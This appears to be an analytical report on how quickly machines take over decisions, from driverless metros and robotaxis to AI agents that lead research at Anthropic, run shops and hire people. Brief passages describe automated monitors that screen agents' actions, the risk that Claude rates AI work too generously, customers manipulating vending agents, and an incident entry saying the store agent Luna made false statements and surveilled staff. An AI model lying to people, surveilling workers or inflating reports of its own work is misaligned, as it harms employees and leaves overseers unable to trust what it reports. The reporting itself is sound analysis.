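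An automatic train has an easier task because it runs on its own track and doesn't have to steer. The first metro line that needed no staff on its trains opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. According to Rail UK, the world's automated lines then took 29 years to reach a total of 500 km and another eight to double. Those lengths were about 5% of the world's metro network in 2010 and 7% in 2018, based on network totals from UITP, the international association for public transport. By the end of 2023 the share had reached 11%, or 2,279 of 20,453 km, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). A separate study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, reported in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, gives only 1,686 km and 9% for 2023.

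By UITP's higher count, the odds of automation rose about 2.3-fold between 2010 and 2023. If the eventual share is 100%, that implies a diffusion time of roughly 70 years, more than twice the tractor's. As with farm horses, new investment is changing before the existing stock. To automate an old line, an operator has to replace its signalling, adapt or replace its trains and often add platform doors, all while carrying passengers. New lines avoid most of this. The world's automated lines grew by nearly 980 km between 2020 and 2023, equal to about 31% of the growth in all metros.

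The industry's association, UITP, found the pace hard to predict. UITP (2018) expected automated lines to triple by 2022, to more than 3,000 km, if every confirmed project kept to its schedule. In 2023 they were still well short of that. But Intelligent Transport's *Automated metros experience surge in global growth* gives an earlier forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, which was too low by UITP's count.

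Lenders could automate decisions without rebuilding physical infrastructure. A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay, based on their financial records. The company Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score for American consumers in 1989, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced automated assessment of home loans in the mid-1990s. In January 1998, 62% of the large American banks that answered a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used scoring for small-business loans. That figure doesn't measure how many decisions were automated, because some banks relied on the score alone while others gave it to a loan officer as one piece of evidence.

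A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan even when a person formally makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks but does not grant or refuse loans. American law focuses on the lender, who must give a rejected applicant specific reasons however complicated the model is.

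### Driverless taxis

In the mid-2010s, Google, Ford and Lyft all expected driverless cars within about five years, but none of their forecasts came true on time. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. The same year, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

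The cars of that period could handle most of what they met on the road. California requires companies to report how often a test driver has to take over, and Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015 and 5,100 in 2016. These figures are only a rough guide, because companies chose the routes and had some discretion over which takeovers to report. But a car that fails once in 5,000 miles still needs a driver, since an American motorist covers that distance in a few months.

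Proving that a self-driving car's failures are rare enough takes much longer than making them rare. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. If a company's cars had the same death rate, their chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about *e* to the power −*n*/80 million. This chance falls to 5% at roughly 240 million miles, so the company would need to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate. Google's cars drove about 636,000 miles in California in 2016. At that pace, driving 240 million miles would have taken nearly four centuries. Less serious crashes and computer simulations provide evidence sooner, but a company then has to argue that this evidence predicts fatal crashes.

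Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, carried its first passenger on public roads with nobody at the wheel in 2015. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and began charging for them in San Francisco in 2023. *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Waymo provided more than 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, double the number a few months earlier. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 a week for April 2025 and 500,000 for March 2026.

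Growth may have slowed since. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In early November, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and gave more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the investment-data company Sacra. That ride figure may be out of date, but official data for California also show modest growth. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's, after Waymo suspended motorway trips for more than two months.

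A company can remove the driver well before its cars stop needing human help. Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in California between July and September, about four for every 100 rides or one for every 206 miles. Waymo says these staff provide information when the car requests it and suggest what to do, while the car keeps control of the driving. These stops are more frequent than test drivers taking the wheel, but the two events are different, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the cars have become worse.

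Little human work is involved. The California stops came to about 1,760 a day, or 73 an hour. If each took five minutes (an invented figure), they would keep about six people busy on average across the state, though Waymo would need more on duty to cover busy periods. Hubbard notes that stops per mile did not change between the second and third quarters. If that continues, the remote workforce will have to grow with the fleet.

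Waymo also needs permission for each new place. Mawakana said that the company could sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but it took far longer where the city or state had no rules for driverless taxis. In August 2026 California's regulator approved expanding the area in Waymo's filings from five counties to 18. Regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

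This process has spread the fleet unevenly. A Bloomberg estimate, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), puts more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in newer markets such as San Antonio and Denver. The three largest markets had about two-thirds of the fleet. Expansion within an existing market can be quick. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

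Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. All vehicles in the state cover roughly 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo's share for the quarter was about 0.04%. Its share of useful travel was smaller, because 47.9% of its miles had no passenger aboard. Those empty miles also involve deciding where to wait for the next fare, which taxi drivers used to do for themselves.

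Waymo's mileage had almost doubled in a year. If the ratio of driverless-taxi miles to all other miles driven in California kept doubling annually, driverless taxis would account for half of the state's driving after about 11 years. If the ratio grew by 50% a year, as September's rides did, that would take about 19 years. Both calculations assume that most people would give up driving their own cars, which the growth of a taxi service can't establish.

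### What these cases imply for running a firm

Machines took over American share trading within a decade or two of the technology working, and probably credit scoring too. Metros have been slower, with 11% of the network automated after 42 years. For taxis, the answer depends on when the technology began to work. Machines have taken over 0.04% of one state's driving in the 11 years since the ride of 2015, but most of the two decades is still to come if we count from the start of public service in 2020. A rule that decisions pass to machines within a decade or two is therefore of limited use for forecasting, because the starting date is clear only in hindsight.

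Machines took over decisions faster in trading and lending than in driving trains and cars. Trading orders and loan applications were already data, or could easily become data, so a firm could hand over the decision by installing a program. Trains and cars are expensive and last a long time, and errors in controlling them can kill people. A forecaster can observe these differences in advance. Office decisions are more like trading and lending than driving, which suggests that AI could take them over faster than it takes over vehicles.

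These five fields are also mostly success stories, which makes automation look quicker and more certain than it is. The property company Zillow used software to estimate prices for homes it bought and resold. It had a clear goal and a great deal of data, but it closed its home-buying business in 2021 after heavy losses, saying it could not forecast prices reliably enough. A trading firm can learn within seconds whether a purchase was a mistake, but buying and reselling a house takes months, so Zillow could own thousands of overpriced homes before the error was plain.

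The argument that these precedents are a poor guide to running a firm rests largely on slow feedback. A trading program or a driverless taxi makes the same kind of choice millions of times, and people can score the results. A board may decide whether to open a factory abroad only once a decade, wait years for the outcome, and never learn what would have happened otherwise. Its members may also disagree about whether to aim for growth or safe dividends.

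City driving weakens this objection somewhat, because it is a broader task than trading or train control. A car may meet roadworks, a police officer's hand signals or a child chasing a ball. Machines now drive in cities commercially with occasional help, though this took years longer than the companies expected. Much of a manager's week also consists of repeated choices with measurable results, such as setting prices, reordering stock and scheduling shifts. Software that manages workers already makes some of these choices.

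A firm could therefore hand most of its decisions, by number, to machines within the time that share trading took. The rest would be the rare, consequential ones, above all the choice of goals. Machines did not take over that choice in any of the five fields, so the history of those fields can't be used to estimate how quickly they might.

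## How much work AI systems do and lead today

Nobody measures AI's share of all work directly, so researchers estimate it from records of how people use AI, tests on professional work and surveys of firms. Nearly all of this evidence covers work that AI performs rather than leads, because a person has usually chosen the task. The exception is a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it stated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D), up from less than 1% in February.

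### Records of use

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in February 2025, on what people use Claude for. A language model matches a sample of conversations to work tasks in the O\*NET catalogue, and Anthropic publishes the totals without revealing individual conversations.

The reports also classify conversations as "automation", in which the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, or "augmentation", in which the two work on it together. Anthropic (2026) counts two patterns as automation. One is a plain instruction, such as a request to translate a document. The other is a feedback loop, such as when Claude edits an email and the user then asks for a more casual version.

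Automation made up 43% of use in Anthropic's first report, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By September 2025 it had reached about 50% on Claude.ai, the chat service, while Anthropic put it at 77% among businesses that connected Claude to their own software. The gap is unsurprising, since a business that uses a program to send Claude a thousand invoices does not have someone discuss each one with it. The overall share of automation can therefore change when customers switch products, even if nobody changes how they handle a given task.

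In 2026 much of the use moved to tools that work for long periods without a reply from the user, such as Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Cowork, which does office work. For its June report, Anthropic rated how much each conversation left Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

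This autonomy rating comes closer than the automation share to measuring how much AI systems direct. A person who asks for a translation delegates all of the work but few of the decisions, because the original text largely settles what the translation should contain. Translations and calculations therefore have some of the lowest autonomy ratings. Apps, games and presentations have some of the highest, although the user still decides that one should be made.

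Claude's users also differ greatly from the workforce as a whole. Programming accounted for 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder, and about 35% of weekday conversations on chat and Cowork were personal. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their responses to their records. Roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for things other than managing, and many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management ability.

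Frequent use is also an unreliable sign of what workers want from AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use around the start of 2025. In 45% of occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

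Researchers outside the AI companies have rebuilt this kind of index from public data. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, began with 3.2 million exchanges between ChatGPT and people given free access to it. Removing duplicates and non-English exchanges left about 1.67 million. A language model classified 47% of those as work-related, and the researchers matched 668,380 to at least one O\*NET task.

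One analysis of conversations with AI found that people used it for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. Anthropic's first report put the figure at about 4%. Neither figure measures how much of an occupation's work AI does, because a task counts once enough conversations match it, even if most people in the job still do it without AI. The lower figure partly reflects older data, since some of the conversations used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

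### Tests on professional work

Usage records show that someone asked an AI system for help, but often not whether the result was any good. Anthropic has tried to measure this by asking Claude to judge from the transcript whether it succeeded. The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that success fell as tasks got longer. But a transcript doesn't show whether a client later rejected the work or a manager found a mistake, so researchers also give AI systems professional tasks and grade the finished product.

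OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals wrote the tasks, and graders compared the AI's work with an expert's. According to Somerstep and colleagues' summary of the original study, graders preferred the AI's work more than half the time in some occupations.

The Remote Labor Index gave a far lower score in the same year. It used complex projects collected from freelancers and tested whether an AI agent could deliver each whole project to a standard that a client would accept. The best early agent did so for 2.5% of projects. Scale AI, which helped create the index, reported that AI could already produce some images, audio and code at a professional level, but failed when a job required complex editing, several tools or close attention to a long specification.

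The two results are compatible because the tests involve different tasks. An AI can beat an expert on a self-contained report and still fail a project that includes the report, a set of drawings and a working model. If a project has 20 steps that must all be right, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 12% of such projects. At 95% per step it will complete 36%, and at 99%, 82%. A score on whole projects can therefore stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly. This is one reason not to treat a 2025 score of 2.5% as a limit on the much stronger models of 2026.

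Somerstep and colleagues think the benchmarks disagree partly because each uses tasks invented for it. They based their test on O\*NET tasks instead. The AI model Kimi K2.5 used these to generate almost 5,000 workplace requests in nine occupations. Each request came with a list of the software actions needed to carry it out. The same model then attempted the requests and also simulated the software. A language model graded the results.

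Kimi usually followed the right sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5, but got only about 60% of the individual software actions right. It averaged 3.7 for keeping its claims to what the software had returned. In a second version of the test, the request left out important details, and a simulated user answered questions and offered guidance. The guidance helped the agent finish the sequence but made its individual actions and factual claims less accurate. If real users have the same effect, a person who checks only the overall plan will miss many errors.

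Testing thousands of cases this way is cheap, but AI wrote the questions, played the user and marked the answers, so anything the models overlook could affect every stage. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid that problem by using human work and human graders, at a much higher cost per task.

In all of these tests, someone has already decided what needs doing. A freelancer delivers the product, but the client chooses to commission it, sets the budget and decides what to do with it. Experiments in which AI runs a shop or hires people come closer to testing whether it can make those decisions.

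### Surveys of firms

Firm surveys cover the ordinary businesses that usage records miss. At the end of July 2026, 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% about eight months earlier. The Bureau last changed the question's wording in November 2025, so these two figures can be compared with each other but not with older ones.

Large companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Profit is a slow and noisy measure of AI's effects, since a firm can pass its savings on to customers or spend them on the AI itself. But if agents had taken over much of the work in most large companies, more respondents would probably report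 an effect on profit.

Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's American corporate customers, including law practices, dental groups and a trucking firm. Of the 100 internal tools that interviewees described in detail, 80 automated something that people had done by hand. Only two firms said that AI had eliminated a whole role and led to someone losing their job, but about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The most valuable uses almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines, much as electric motors had required new factory layouts. These counts do not describe American business as a whole, because the economists chose the firms for variety and drew them from Anthropic's customers, which would not include firms that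 had tried AI and given it up.

### How much of its own development Claude leads

Anthropic's 26% is the closest thing to a published measurement of AI in charge of work. The company calls the measure the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. It rests on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each by how far current systems automate it:

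| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | All the work |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large parts, under close direction | Makes the decisions and fits the parts together |
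| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

"Leading" on this scale means less than directing. At level 4, the AI makes many of the decisions about how to do a task, but a person still asks for the task and approves the result. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run failed, correct it once and accept its answer. Claude has then done most of the investigation, but the researcher decided that this failure mattered more than another.

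Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at level 3 or above in August 2026, and that none of the work measured was at level 5. Level 5 would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

The share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A logistic curve through those two points, with February set at exactly 1%, would reach 90% early in 2027. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the cut-off between levels makes this one weaker. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, roughly two-thirds is at level 3. Many of those tasks may be close to the boundary with level 4, so a modest improvement in the models could move a large group of them across it. The share Claude "leads" would then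 rise by much more than the amount of human work fell.

These ratings are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective", and Anthropic had its Claude models rate the company's work from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude could be too generous to work done by AI. The records could also mislead an impartial rater, because an agent leaves a written record of nearly everything it does, whereas a researcher may change a project's direction in an unrecorded conversation. Independent raters could test for both problems by interviewing the researchers about a random sample of tasks and comparing their answers with Claude's ratings.

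Much of the remaining supervision is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reached a person. These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, while the researchers who supervise the agents judge whether an experiment was worth running and whether its result was correct.

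Those researchers and their colleagues cannot read everything the agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that in August the agents in employees' interactive sessions logged six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Either way, human attention already limits how much the agents can do.

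Between August and October 2026, METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting people and that its fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

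If Claude did the 26% instantly and without needing checks, and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the same research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.8 times. On these assumptions, much of the gain has to come from tasks in which people still make the decisions and AI helps them work faster.

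The calculation assumes the company does the same work as before, which is probably wrong. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason. With cheap agents, a team might run a thousand extra experiments that people would not have had time for. AI's share of the work would then rise steeply, even if people still made all the decisions they made before.

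The public cannot check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made the assessment harder to verify but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but did not say which. According to his summary, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

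Anthropic is also close to the most favourable case for AI systems to lead work. Its staff know the models better than almost anyone, its work is mostly on computers, and it has strong reasons to try delegation early. A hospital or a building firm has none of these advantages, so the 26% may show what is possible in one kind of office rather than what is typical.

### Why these figures are not shares of the economy

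It would be easy to read "22% of firms use AI" as meaning that AI does about a fifth of the work. To get from one to the other takes at least two more numbers. If *f* is the share of firms that use AI, *t* the share of tasks in those firms that involve it, and *d* the share of those tasks that people delegate to it, then

AI's share of all tasks = *f* × *t* × *d*

Only *f* comes from a representative survey. The values of *t* and *d* below are assumptions, chosen to show how much they matter.

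| Case | Firms using AI (*f*, Census) | Their tasks that involve AI (*t*, assumed) | Of those, delegated (*d*, assumed) | AI's share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 10% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 22% | 25% | 40% | 2.2% |
| High | 22% | 50% | 77% | 8.5% |

The same survey result is therefore compatible with answers that differ by a factor of almost 20. The high case uses 77%, which was the automation share among businesses that had connected Claude to their software in 2025. That is probably too high for an ordinary firm, because businesses usually build such a connection to automate something.

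The multiplication also treats all firms as the same size. If the firms that use AI did half the country's work (again an assumption), the middle case would rise from 2.2% to 5%. Counting employees who use AI without telling their employer would raise it further. Even the high case is far below Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's estimate that people could at least partly delegate 35.2% of the world's task time.

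All of these results are shares of tasks, so they are not estimates of how much work AI directs. To estimate how much work AI both chose and did, one would have to multiply the share of delegated work by the fraction of it that AI chose, which no survey has measured. If that fraction were 10%, the middle case would fall to 0.2%. But this calculation leaves out work that people do on software's instructions, because they still perform it themselves.

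## AI systems that direct hired people

An AI system can direct physical work without a robot by paying people to do it. It has to describe the job, find someone willing, pay them and check the result, and software for each step already exists. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to arrive before fully automated factories because it requires only better reasoning and planning, while a robot workforce would also take years to manufacture. Andon Labs is a start-up that puts AI models in charge of small businesses. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, expects AI systems to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*.

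### Algorithmic management

Software already directs the work of millions of people. A ride-hailing app offers each ride to a particular driver, sets the fare and can suspend a driver whose ratings fall. Delivery apps manage couriers similarly. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows a worker which shelf to visit next and records how long each item takes. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that more than 28 million people in the EU worked through digital platforms, which include ride-hailing and delivery apps.

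The practice has spread beyond those apps. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu of the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, as did 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, though many worried that nobody was clearly accountable or that they could not follow the software's logic. As with the surveys of AI adoption, these figures count firms that use any such tool, so the share of decisions made with the tools could be much lower.

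The EU's workplace safety agency surveyed about 27,000 European workers in 2022. Of these, 52% said that digital technology determined the pace of their work, and 37% said that it increased surveillance. Only 19% said that it reduced their autonomy.

The effects on output are moderate. Cramer and Krueger, in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016), found that the share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30% higher for Uber drivers than for taxi drivers. They attributed part of the difference to Uber's matching software and the rest to its size, its flexible supply of drivers and the inefficient rules that taxis had to follow.

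In an experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a machine give half the workers their lists of items to pick and a person give the other half theirs. The workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer and picked items 16% to 18% more efficiently. Because the same rule produced both sets of lists, the gain came from how workers felt about receiving them from a machine.

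Software that closely directs workers can also harm them. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputed the report, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the work quotas it enforced.

Software may have been dismissing people for years. According to a letter first published by The Verge in 2019 and quoted by Futurism, Amazon's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon objected to the reporting and said it would never dismiss anyone without first giving them its fullest support, but identified no specific errors.

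Like the trading programs and driverless trains described earlier, all these programs work within goals and rules that a company has chosen. A program that assigns rides, for example, can't decide to open a shop. A few small experiments have tested whether a general-purpose AI model can make a wider range of decisions.

### Shops and a café with AI managers

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claudius sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools. The shop did better, but because Anthropic combined these changes, it is impossible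 to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

Customers could still exploit the agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from its customers on very poor terms.

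In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, with instructions to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The founders told reporters they did not expect the shop to be lucrative (SFist, 2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start and on Claude Opus 4.8 by August.

Luna made most of the decisions a shop's owner-manager would make. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and branding. It also hired contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and took on two full-time workers, who greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, claims that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and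 asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Nobody outside the company has verified that account.

People stocked the shelves, and Andon Labs helped with difficult jobs such as permits. The company formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and gives them legal protection. It also reserves the right to overrule any illegal or unethical decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

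The agent, Luna, made some mistakes that few human managers would make, such as getting the shop ready for opening day but failing to schedule any staff. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also made false statements about the shop, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

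In August 2026 Luna became, as far as Andon Labs knew, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's own handbook, a written warning was due after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna kept giving informal warnings and extra training. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that Andon Labs then told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

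By that account, people raised the question, pointed Luna to the rules and acted on its answer. Luna reached a judgement that Petersson thinks a human manager would have reached much sooner. Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced gave the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated. If the replays began with the same prompting, they tested whether a model would dismiss a persistently late worker when asked, which is easier than noticing the problem unprompted. Petersson says that failing to act without a prompt is a persistent weakness of AI agents.

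The shop has sales but no profit. NDTV reports that its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, or about $7,800 a month. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage, roughly $19 an hour, would cost about $6,600 a month before any rent or stock, so the fall in the balance may not include all of the shop's costs. Some of the spending was also for one-time setup. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, local reporter Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, its losses are weak evidence of what a serious attempt at retail would earn, and its publicity may make the agent look better than it is.

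Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages everything except making and serving the coffee. When it needed a barista, it posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offer, according to Fortune (2026). In its first week of ordering, it bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches, to replace fresh ones that spoiled too quickly. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' description, quoted in Willison (2026). By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet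 Mona*.

The baristas knew that eggs explode and that the kitchen had no stove, and they corrected the agent even though nobody paid them to supervise it. Much of the human contribution to an AI-run business may consist of corrections like these, which would not appear as human direction in a log of decisions.

### RentAHuman

Andon Labs' agents hire a few people for steady jobs. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. A requester posts a job with a price, and workers apply. Agents can post jobs through an API (an interface for programs) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools.

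Far more people signed up than there was work for. Within two weeks, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted 303 publicly visible postings on 20 February. Some sought hundreds of workers, for example to follow a social media account. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, or one for about every 45 registered workers. Requesters had filled only 1% to 2% of the places, and the paper's totals are inconsistent on the exact figure.

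Software posted 99 of the 303 jobs (33%), 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The share fell to 24% after the launch week. A person could have written those postings and used a program to submit them, so AI may not have chosen all of these jobs. But some patterns suggest automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and others told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the requester's own computer could read. The count could also be too low, because a program that controls an ordinary web browser looks like a person.

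A few of the jobs closely fit the idea of AI-directed labour. One automated system paid people to telephone organisations, ask set questions and return the answers to a program. An account named "Clawdia" posted a job delivering an item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. But 92% of the postings allowed remote work, which an AI agent might soon do itself.

Three months later, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. The site labelled the requester as human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72 and as "other" in 31. These labels are unreliable. In February, at least 96 of the 99 jobs posted by software had been labelled "human". Nearly half of the listings required some action in the physical world. The share was 75% for requesters labelled as agents or bots and 45% for those labelled human,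 as one would expect if agents hire people for what they can't do themselves. But the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses for a new study.

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported his comment in *Hire a human*, an October article for the newspaper El País, and judged the site's success "symbolic for now". An artist in Budapest paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The artist had thought of the job and written the sign, so a person directed all the work.

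The imbalance between workers and jobs suggests that this market is limited by a shortage of AI systems, or people using them, with physical jobs worth paying for, rather than by a shortage of willing workers. The half a million profiles overstate how many people are ready to work, because registration costs almost nothing. But the 303 postings attracted at least 29,953 applications, more than two for every place.

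### The estimate of a tenfold gain

Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI direction could eventually raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over much of the work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time, improve the processes of whole factories and coordinate people across large projects. Their estimate, in what they call a rough research note, has three factors:

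| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean |
| Better-run organisations | About 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the mean |
| More manual workers | About 2x | People whose office work AI has taken over move to manual jobs |

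The product is 12, which they round to 10.

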